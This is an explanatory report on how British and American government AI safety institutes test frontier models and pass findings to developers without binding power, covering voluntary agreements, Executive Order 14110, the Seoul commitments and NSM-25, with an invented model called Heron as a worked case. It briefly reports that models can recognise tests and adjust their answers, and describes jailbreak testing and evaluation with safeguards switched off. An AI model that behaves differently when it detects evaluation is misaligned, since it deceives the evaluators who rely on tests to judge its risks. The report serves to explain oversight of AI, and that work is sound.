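# How government AI safety institutes report serious risks to developers and seek fixes without binding authority

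## What AI safety institutes are and what they can ask of developers

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The British one, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In autumn 2026 CAISI officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump signed a directive that Tom's Hardware covered in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

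The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Much of their work is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its public release. If a test reveals a serious risk, the institute can tell the developer and propose a fix, but it can neither force the developer to apply the fix nor block the release.

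In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced systems and had no regulatory powers. They saw some advantage in lacking these powers, because a small expert staff could move quickly without the procedures and political fights that come with them.

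A regulator has that right. The EU AI Office, for example, evaluates models much as an institute does but also enforces a law. The news agency AP contrasted CAISI with the US car-safety regulator in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026. The car-safety regulator crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. CAISI runs the equivalent of the crash tests and has published some of its results, but it does not prescribe standards.

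A standards body writes down how to build or measure something, for any company to follow. CAISI does some of this work. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists guidelines and voluntary standards among its tasks. An evaluation, by contrast, covers one model from one company and does not end in a certificate. The British trade association techUK (2024) reported that the UK institute meant its tests as early warnings of harm and would not label any system "safe" or "unsafe".

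Institutes are harder to distinguish from private evaluators. Non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research run similar tests. The British institute is much larger than these groups, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), in a field that probably employs only a few hundred people. CAISI, with $10 million a year, is much closer to them in size. Both kinds of tester also depend on the developer's goodwill. AP noted that AI companies can limit or end a private firm's access. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a company can also withdraw from its arrangement with the British institute at any time, and the institute has no recourse.

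The institutes' remaining advantage is access to secret information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British institute's founding document, held that only governments can run national-security evaluations because these require very sensitive information. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, made a similar argument in November 2026, saying that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Both the UK government and Gottheimer were defending their own policies, but the point about clearances is hard to dispute.

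### The main institutes

| Country | Institute and parent body | Legal basis | Power over developers | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI (now CAISSI); NIST, Commerce Department | No statute of its own; voluntary agreements with developers | None | December 2026 |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute; Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No statute | None | May 2026 |
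| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute; Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Government decision, February 2024 | None | October 2024 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, May 2024 | None | October 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute; Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the Act | January 2026 |
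| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute; federal innovation ministry | Government programme, no statute | None | November 2024 |

Legislators have tried to change the arrangements in the first two rows. A US House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In early December, three broader bills that would let the US government block dangerous models were still options before Congress, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In Britain, the government's legislative programme for the year contained no AI bill, according to the IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, although the governing Labour party had promised binding rules in 2024.

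The institutes differ a good deal in what they do. Araujo and colleagues expected the British and American institutes to develop tests and the Japanese institute mostly to adopt them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) shows a similar division in a joint exercise on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and data leakage, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but a lead institute ran them on its own platform and set the scoring rules, so an institute in Kenya's position has little of its own to show a developer.

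### One evaluation, step by step

The British AI Safety Institute described its evaluation procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, before it changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute said that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every release, so it picked models by their estimated risk. In its first year, it chose systems likely to match or beat the best so far. Staff write the tests, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they see the model, because a company close to launch may leave them little time.

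The institute also wants access to the version that the public will get and to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It asks to be able to switch off safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers). Testers need this access because when a model refuses to design a pathogen, they cannot tell whether it is able to. American practice is similar. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice of May 2026, reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards and that the agreements allow tests in classified environments.

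To protect developers' confidentiality, the British institute gives each company and exercise a code name and restricts knowledge of them to named staff. In return, it would like a guarantee that the developer does not log its queries, since logs would expose the test questions.

The tests of dangerous capabilities come in three tiers, and a worrying result in one triggers the next:

1. Automated tests put questions and longer tasks to the model, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. Some tasks require the model to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden "flag". With checking and reporting, this takes one to two weeks.
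2. Staff then work by hand for another week or two, with prompts and attack strategies designed for the particular model and some probing by specialists.
3. For a large jump in capability the institute adds full expert testing and sometimes an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. This can take several weeks.

The institute itself warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone. A low score may only mean that nobody found the right prompt. Automatic graders also make mistakes, and in the joint exercise on agents they disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A harder problem is that models can recognise a test and adjust their answers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* puts their detection accuracy as high as 80%. Tests can therefore show that a model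 is able to complete a dangerous task, but they provide only weak evidence that it can't.

Testers also try to get around the model's safeguards. A technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and it is universal if it unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. These results need to be read alongside those from capability tests, because a jailbreak matters far more in a model that can provide dangerous information.

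The institute then reports to the developer, ideally early enough for the developer to act before release. Useful feedback is specific, such as an attack that worked or a subject on which the model complied with openly harmful requests. The developer needs enough detail to fix the flaw, but if the institute reveals its whole method, its next test becomes easier to pass. When the British institute wrote its account, it was still working out how to disclose findings that touched on national security.

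The developer then decides whether to retrain the model, add a classifier, limit who gets access, or release the model as it stands. NIST calls such fixes "voluntary product improvements". A retest would show whether a fix worked, but the developer controls the new access and extra time it would require.

Publication is also optional. The British institute planned from the start to keep its methods confidential and publish only selected results, techUK reported. It sometimes publishes quickly. It released findings within six days of the American developer Anthropic announcing its Mythos model in April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls public reporting on government tests uncommon and limited, and treats Britain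 as the exception. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, AP reported. Outsiders therefore usually cannot see the most important steps: what the institute told the company, what the company changed, and whether the change held up.

### Findings, determinations, recommendations and orders

Accounts of government testing often conflate four acts that different parties perform and that have different consequences. An invented model, Heron, can help distinguish them.

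A *finding* is what an evaluation shows about a model's capabilities or safeguards. For example, Heron broke into six of ten simulated hospital networks with its safeguards off, and a single jailbreak got the same help from the version meant for release.

A *determination* is an official judgement that a model meets a stated threshold, such as significant harm to public safety. A designated official reads the results and signs a memorandum concluding that Heron could significantly disrupt essential services, within the meaning of a government directive.

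A *recommendation* is a proposed fix that the developer is free to decline. For example, an institute might suggest that the developer train a classifier against a jailbreak and delay the launch by two weeks.

An *order* is a command the developer must legally obey. For example, an agency with statutory powers might forbid the company to release Heron until the jailbreak no longer works, and fine it if it disobeys.

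The step from finding to determination is the easiest to miss. Six networks out of ten is a measurement. Whether it amounts to significant harm depends on where the threshold is set and who has the authority to apply it, and more testing can't settle either question. In describing its methods, the British AI Security Institute said that it had only begun to identify such thresholds, and that evaluators and companies still needed a shared standard for them.

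The four acts (finding, recommendation, determination and order) also need not follow one another. An institute can recommend a fix for a flaw that no official has judged serious, and many useful fixes probably address such flaws. A determination may impose no obligation on anyone. An agency that ran no tests can issue an order based on evidence the developer has never seen. A typical institute produces findings and recommendations but cannot issue orders. Either the institute or another part of government may make determinations.

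### Why a developer would cooperate

A company might have at least five reasons to give officials an unreleased product with its protections removed, even though the officials may find fault with it. These reasons are hypotheses, and they predict somewhat different behaviour.

One reason developers may cooperate is that governments know things about attackers that companies do not. The British AI Security Institute claimed a unique ability to build this knowledge into its tests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that government testers who draw on intelligence can do better than commercial ones, though it discusses attacks on the companies' infrastructure rather than tests of their models. If developers want access to this knowledge, they should cooperate most readily on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, where governments hold secret information.

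Developers may also value publicly funded expert testing because an outside team finds flaws that their own staff missed. A company with this motive would gladly fix a specific jailbreak, but it would be less keen on advice to delay a launch, since it would lose money and learn nothing about the product from the delay.

Developers also have a reputational reason to submit to testing. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the British institute, told The Star, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." A company that submits to outside testing can answer that criticism. This motive should make developers eager to announce that a test took place, but less eager to have a bad result published.

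Sales to government are a fourth possible explanation, since a supplier has reason to stay on good terms with a large customer. But Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI while the Pentagon had it designated as a supply-chain risk and the administration had set out a six-month phase-out of its products. Anthropic may have hoped to win the business back, but current sales do not explain its choice.

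The last reason developers cooperate is to avoid stricter laws. Araujo and colleagues thought that government status had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused risked stronger enforcement later. If so, cooperation should grow when legislation looks likely and fade when it doesn't. AP mentions that in 2026 OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That request fits this explanation, but it fits a wish for good free testing equally well.

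An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill also has a reason to go easy on the company's current model, because it needs access to the next one. Araujo and colleagues recorded the criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

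## 2023 to August 2024: from summit promises to signed agreements

The institutes' close relationship with developers began before the institutes existed. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), each of them agreed to let British officials test new models before release. A government task force, then about a month old, would provide the testers. In June, Sunak told a technology conference in London that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

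Officials had negotiated this wording with the companies but had not settled what access meant in practice. The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. With the weights, testers can examine a model's inner workings and run it on a secure government computer. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable intellectual property and handing them to one government would have invited the same request from others. The government dropped the request when it became clear that a chat interface was enough for its planned tests. TIME reports that officials privately conceded they should never have asked and thought it more important to keep the companies friendly than to press them.

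Testing on the companies' own computers created another problem, because staff there could watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed to ask about harmless stand-ins instead of typing classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. In its own account of its methods, the institute described a no-logging guarantee only as something it would like, so the terms may have differed from company to company.

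### The Bletchley summit and the two institutes

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives of the main AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The UK government, as chair, summarised what they had agreed in *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants acknowledged that new models needed rigorous assessment before and after release, and that developers had the responsibility to test their models and the technical means to fix them. Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models developed within their countries. They also planned to share results with other countries where people would use the models, if they could do so safely.

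In a press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving safety judgements solely to the companies. The summary supports a weaker reading, because no named company promises in it to hand over a model by a given date, and the participants did not agree on what would happen if a test revealed a danger. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported at the time of the summit that it was unclear whether the testing agreement was voluntary or binding.

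A smaller group of companies made specific promises of access. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic voluntarily committed before the summit to give the British institute access to their latest models ahead of release.

Sunak launched the UK's AI Safety Institute at the summit as the successor to his task force. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including some that companies would release in 2024. By February 2024 it reported having two dozen researchers. According to MeriTalk, NIST set up the US institute at President Biden's direction to support the Commerce Department's new tasks under an executive order on AI. TIME put the British institute's funding at £100 million, around ten times the US institute's budget.

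### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden had signed that order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), three days before the Bletchley testing session. In it, he instructed the Commerce Secretary to require certain developers to report to the government, including on their safety test results. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center at George Mason University describes as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence.

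The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It gave three examples of such tasks:

- helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
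- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically across many targets;
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its safeguards stopped users from using these capabilities, so a developer could not avoid the duty by training the model to refuse.

An official would have struggled to apply this definition to a model that nobody had tested yet. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order used computing power instead. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as genes. Anyone can check such a threshold without judging how dangerous the model is, but it measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do.

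Developers of these models had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the models' weights and how they secured those weights. Finally, they had to supply the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and describe any measures they had taken in response. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

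Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes these provisions as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting. However, for the period before NIST's guidance, the wording covers only the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no tests apparently had no results to send.

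This duty differed from voluntary testing in its legal force and in what the government received. The order required a company to describe its own tests but not to let officials use the model. Under a voluntary arrangement, officials could run their own tests, but only for as long as the company agreed. The two could have complemented each other, since an institute with access could check the company's reports. But even if the results were alarming, the reporting provisions did not let officials make a company fix a flaw or delay a launch, and institutes have no such power either.

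President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service. The instruction to require safety reports ended with it, less than fifteen months after Biden signed the order. In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration justified the revocation by saying the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Biden had based the duty on an existing defence law and his own authority, so his successor could remove it without a vote in Congress. The voluntary agreements the US institute signed in August 2024 lasted longer, and the two sides renegotiated them in 2026.

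### Complaints about access in early 2024

*AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that, by February 2024, companies wanted to know how long the British tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. The main gap in the Bletchley arrangement was that a company that had agreed to a test could not know whether an unfavourable finding would lead to a private conversation, a request for delay or a public warning.

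The British government gave a partial answer. It would share findings with developers "as appropriate", and if it found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching", according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. This was probably as far as the government could go without a law. Its answer did not specify who would decide which action was relevant, or what would happen if a company disagreed. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, defended the tests by pointing out that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* reported. Google DeepMind confirmed that it was working with the institute on evaluations, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

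According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April that three of the four major developers that had promised access before release had yet to provide it. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark telling Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

Clark's reply is consistent with Anthropic's published position. Anthropic's *Third-party testing* called for an initial period of practice runs to make sure that tests worked, were feasible and could withstand outside checking. An unproven test run shortly before a launch could take up a company's time and yield little useful information. But difficulty does not fully explain why one company had apparently provided access and three had not.

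It is unclear how far the companies broke their word. "Early or priority access" could mean access months before a model's launch, or quick and generous access afterwards. Tech Policy Press found that OpenAI had shared models with the institute after launch, but was unsure whether OpenAI had shared any beforehand. TIME later reported that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release and, according to two people familiar with the matter, had found no significant new risks. Google released that model in February 2024, so it was probably the exception in Politico's count.

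The situation soon improved. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that the British institute had tested the model before deployment. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that a purely voluntary system made this hard to avoid. That may be why journalists, rather than the institute, made the complaints public.

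### What the Seoul commitments added

The next summit opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, less than a month after the Politico report. Sixteen companies signed voluntary promises, which the host governments of the UK and South Korea published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included the main American developers and companies from China, South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates.

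The most important addition was a procedure for deciding when a risk was too high. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. The company would explain how it had chosen these thresholds, assess its models against them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release the model.

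This went beyond the published summary of the Bletchley testing session, which had set no level of risk that should stop a release. But each company still set its own thresholds and judged whether its models crossed them. If the developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, had signed, it would have set the threshold for attacks on hospital networks and decided whether breaking into six networks out of ten exceeded it. Governments could contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", and companies should likewise consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". The signatories did not promise to give any institute a model before release.

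The commitments also favoured some institutes over others by giving a special place to a company's "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Under the commitments, a company should give trusted parties, including this government, the details that were too sensitive to publish. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the home government was the United States. The British institute had the largest testing programme, but for these companies it fell under looser categories, such as independent evaluators or "other bodies their governments deem appropriate".

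Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but told Computer Weekly that regulation would have to accompany it. The magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, given the trouble over access. A spokesperson did not address the access problem, replying that the agreements "speak for themselves".

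The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations also agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help in building biological or chemical weapons. A shared threshold would have given officials their own standard for judging a finding, but the nations had agreed only to work on one.

### The US agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024, the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding, which records what the two parties intend to do together. The memoranda were more specific about the timing of access than Sunak's deal, which had rested on a vague phrase. They provided for the institute to have access to major new models "prior to and following" their public release.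 Access after release matters because companies keep changing their models and users find weaknesses that testers missed.

The agreements also provided for joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to give both companies feedback on "potential safety improvements to their models", which this report classes as recommendations. It did not announce any commitment by the companies to adopt the improvements or to explain why if they declined.

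The American institute would work closely with its British counterpart to prepare the feedback. The two had signed a partnership in April 2024, and the British institute had already used it to share its results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as MeriTalk reported. The partnership gave the smaller American institute access to British test results. It also brought British findings to a company's home government, which had the stronger claim to be heard under the Seoul commitments.

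Both companies praised the arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level", according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. He may have been thinking of California. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) reported that the state's legislators were due to vote, possibly that same week, on a bill to regulate AI broadly. The timing is consistent with the idea that companies cooperate to avoid stricter laws, but it doesn't prove it, since Anthropic was already sharing models with the British institute.

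NIST announced the purpose of the memoranda without publishing their text. The public therefore knows who signed, that access covers the periods before and after release, and that the institute would do research and offer feedback. NIST did not disclose:

- how many days before a launch the testers would receive a model;
- which models counted as "major";
- whether the testers could switch off safeguards;
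- who could see or publish the results;
- how long the agreements would last, or how either side could end them.

These details largely determine how useful the access is. If an institute receives a model two days before launch, it has no time for full expert testing, and the developer has no time to fix any problems the institute finds.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements". On that description, either side could withdraw, and neither could enforce the agreement in court. The presidential memorandum of October 2024 directed the institute to test at least two frontier models before release, but it still called for "voluntary" testing, according to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*.

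A withdrawal would have hurt the institute more than the company. The company would have given up free expert advice and faced awkward questions about an arrangement it had publicly praised. The institute would have lost its only way to examine that company's models before release. It could still have tested each model afterward, as any customer can, but only with the safeguards in place and too late to influence the launch.

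## October 2024: the US rule on models that could significantly harm public safety

The agreements of August 2024 gave the US institute access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but NIST's announcement did not explain how the wider government would handle an alarming result. President Biden gave officials a procedure on 24 October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. Much of the memorandum covers how military and intelligence agencies should acquire and use AI, but Section 3.3 covers the dangers of the models themselves. Paragraph (e)(iv) of that section applies to large models whose capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly".

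A national security memorandum is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Officials must carry it out, within the law and their budgets, but it places no duties on private companies. Paragraph (e)(iv) therefore set out what officials should do once they believed a model was dangerous. It applied until President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

### A single point of contact

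Paragraph (c) made the institute the "primary United States Government point of contact" for developers who let officials test their models, before or after release. The Commerce Department had to build a lasting ability to lead unclassified tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act on their own. Where appropriate, testers would also look at harms to privacy, free expression and equal treatment. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks, and other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields. Biden described both the classified and the unclassified tests as voluntary.

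The evening before publication, a senior official called the memorandum "a formal charter" for the institute in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024). The institute had no statute of its own, so a presidential mandate strengthened its position within the government. A later president could withdraw that mandate without asking Congress.

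Developers had reason to want a single contact because several agencies were interested in dangerous models. Without one, a company preparing a launch might have had to negotiate access, confidentiality and timing with each agency.

Paragraph (d) limited the institute's role. Agencies could still run their own tests on models they were considering buying, even before public release. The institute also did not judge whether a model was suitable for national-security work. A company seeking to sell a model to the Pentagon would discuss the purchase with the Pentagon's testers and the danger to the public with the institute.

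### How paragraph (e)(iv) worked

The procedure began with a determination by the institute "or another agency" that a model met the standard of significant harm. The memorandum uses the definitions in Executive Order 14110, in which "agency" covers executive departments but excludes independent regulatory agencies. The Energy Department could therefore make a determination, and so could the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department.

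Biden did not specify which official in an agency should decide, or how senior that person had to be. The agency did not need to have tested the model itself, so it could presumably rely on another agency's results or on intelligence reports. The institute might therefore have had to deliver the agency's judgement even if its own experts disagreed. Section 3.3 contained no procedure for resolving such a disagreement.

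The clause applied only to a "dual-use foundation model", the category covered by the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110. The definition in the Federal Register (2023) required a model to be broadly trained, have tens of billions of parameters, be skilled at dangerous tasks and be useful in many contexts. Such a model would also generally use self-supervision, or learning from data that people have not labelled. A small, specialised model could therefore fall outside the definition however dangerous it was. For instance, a model with one billion parameters that designed toxins would have too few parameters and probably too narrow a use. The order's reporting duty had a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, but paragraph (e)(iv) had no similar exception.

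The institute's tests covered a slightly different group, "frontier AI models", which the memorandum defined as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance. A model leaves this group when newer ones overtake it, but it can remain a dual-use foundation model for as long as anyone can use it. Officials could therefore make a determination about an old model. But if the developer had already published the model's weights, a recommendation would have had little effect, because the developer could not recall the copies.

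Officials had to judge what a model could do, regardless of how well its safeguards worked. The definition also disregarded safeguards. This approach is useful because users find jailbreaks, and a thief who steals the weights can remove trained refusals. But most people only use the protected version, so judging a model by its capabilities alone may exaggerate the danger of releasing it.

The threshold was vague because neither the memorandum nor the order's definitions explained "public safety" or "significantly". The clause could apply only to models that performed well at tasks that posed a "serious risk". The natural reading is that a determination also required evidence that the model could cause harm on a large scale, and to public safety in particular. Otherwise, officials would have had to make a determination for every dual-use foundation model, and the words about significant harm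 would have added nothing. On this reading, a model that was very good at stealing trade secrets might threaten economic security without meeting the standard.

Even on this reading, two agencies could reach different conclusions about Heron, the invented model that broke into six of ten simulated hospital networks. One might consider how many patients would lose treatment in an attack, and the other whether criminals could already do as much damage with existing tools. The order's weapons example involved such a comparison, since it referred to "substantially lowering the barrier" for non-experts. Paragraph (e)(iv) involved no comparison with existing tools, and "could be used" did not require officials to estimate how likely an attack was.

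After a determination, the institute would be the primary channel for telling the developer. It would pass on the government's findings and "any associated recommendations regarding risk mitigation". Because of the word "any", officials could warn a company about its model without proposing a fix. "Primary" left some room for other channels, so an NSA official who knew the company's security staff could still have called them directly.

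### What the clause left out

Biden set deadlines for many of the tasks in section 3.3, but none for the institute to tell a developer about a dangerous model. The notification clause also lacked criteria for deciding whether a model was dangerous, such as a list of capabilities or a minimum level of harm.

The developer had no formal right to see the evidence, dispute the determination before it became final, or appeal afterwards. A company would probably have replied anyway, and the institute had good reason to listen because it depended on the company's cooperation, but nobody in government had to answer or reconsider. Section 8 of the White House memorandum also ruled out any new rights enforceable in court, so neither a company suing over a mistaken determination nor a member of the public demanding a warning could have relied on it.

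Officials did not have to publish a determination or inform the model's users, and the developer did not have to adopt the recommendations, explain a refusal, delay a launch or allow a second test.

Some of these omissions had good reasons. A detailed list of dangerous capabilities could have become outdated within months, and attackers might have learned from a published determination which model to use. The duty to respond was missing because a president cannot normally impose new obligations on companies unless a law gives him the power. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act to require developers to report their test results, but he did not invoke it in NSM-25.

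The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 might have filled part of the gap, because developers had to describe the measures they had taken to make their models safer. The government could have warned a company through the institute and later learned from the company's reports whether it had acted. The Congressional Research Service records that Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the two provisions coexisted for only 88 days.

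The revocation also affected the memorandum, which relied on the revoked order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. NSM-25 did not provide for this situation, and it stayed in force for more than sixteen months afterwards. Officials could presumably have kept using the old definition, but its legal standing was less clear.

### The tests and reports behind a determination

The rest of section 3.3 was meant to provide the evidence a determination needed. The institute had to "pursue" voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". It could have met this requirement by asking, even if every company had refused.

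The tests would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour on its own, or automate the creation of other models with these abilities. The institute then had to give the developer and the president's national security adviser feedback on the risks it had found and "any appropriate mitigations prior to deployment". The phrase is slightly ambiguous, but it was evidently meant to let the developer fix problems before launch.

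This table lists the main tasks in section 3.3 that could produce or record evidence about a dangerous model. Dates are counted from the day Biden signed the memorandum.

| Task | Responsible agency | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Develop classified tests of models' ability to assist cyberattacks | NSA | 21 February 2025 |
| Seek to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department | 21 February 2025 |
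| Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release | US institute | 22 April 2025 |
| Issue guidance on testing models and managing their risks | US institute | 22 April 2025 |
| Complete first nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model | Energy Department | 22 April 2025 |
| Plan future classified tests for chemical and biological threats | Energy and Homeland Security departments, with the US institute | 22 May 2025 |
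| Report to the president on the year's safety assessments | US institute | 21 July 2025, then yearly |
| Report to the president on nuclear and radiological evaluations | Energy Department | 21 July 2025, then yearly |
| Send results of safety tests to the institute | All agencies that run or fund such tests | 30 days after each test |

All the fixed dates in the table fell after Trump took office. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the experts who annotated the memorandum for the Washington think tank CNAS in *Noteworthy* (2024), pointed out that such deadlines would depend on the next administration "choosing to take up the baton".

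The 30-day rule let the institute see test results from across the government. Without it, the NSA might have known that a model was good at hacking while the institute, which spoke to the developer every week, did not. However, agencies only had to share results in ways consistent with protecting classified information, and the most worrying results were probably also the most likely to be classified.

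Secrecy had benefits for testing. Caleb Withers, another of the CNAS experts, argued that unclassified tests have obvious limits for a subject such as nuclear weapons, and that governments hold specialised data that could greatly improve a model's performance. A hostile government might use similar data to make a commercial model more dangerous, so testers need to know what effect it would have. The Energy Department therefore had to test models in their ordinary form and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make them more capable. It had 30 days to complete its first evaluations once its nuclear security branch had a model at the right level of classification.

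Withers also warned that other countries could mistake this work for weapons development. The White House had required the departments planning chemical and biological tests to include safeguards against such misunderstandings.

The institute's yearly report to the president came closest to a check on what developers did. In it, the institute had to summarise the findings from its own assessments and those that others had shared with it, and state whether it had thought any fixes necessary and whether those fixes had worked. To judge properly whether a fix had worked, the institute would often have needed to test the model again, which gave it a reason to ask for a retest, though the developer could refuse. The Energy Department similarly had to recommend in its yearly report whether anyone needed to take corrective action.

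### An invented case: Heron and the NSA

Suppose that Heron's developer lent the model to the NSA early in 2025 and planned to launch it on 31 March. On 3 March the NSA finished a classified test in which Heron, with its safeguards off, took control of a copy of a real hospital network by exploiting a software flaw that was not publicly known.

The NSA had 30 days to send the result to the institute, so it could have waited until 2 April, two days after the launch. Instead, it sent the result within a week, and a senior NSA official determined that Heron's capabilities could be used to significantly harm public safety. The institute had run no test of its own, but it was now responsible for telling the developer.

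The institute called the company on 12 March. It could not describe the software flaw because the NSA had classified it and section 3.3 had no procedure for giving secret details to a developer's staff. It could report only that Heron could take over the kind of network hospitals use. It recommended that the company postpone the launch by six weeks and train a classifier to block requests for help with such attacks.

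The company declined. It replied that the public version of Heron refused these requests, and that criminals already broke into hospitals without Heron's help. The claim about refusals was relevant to whether a delay was worthwhile, but it did not contradict the determination, which concerned only capabilities. The institute could have tested the claim by trying to jailbreak the public version, if the company had given it access before launch. Answering the point about criminals would have required comparing attackers' success with and without Heron, which the NSA had not done.

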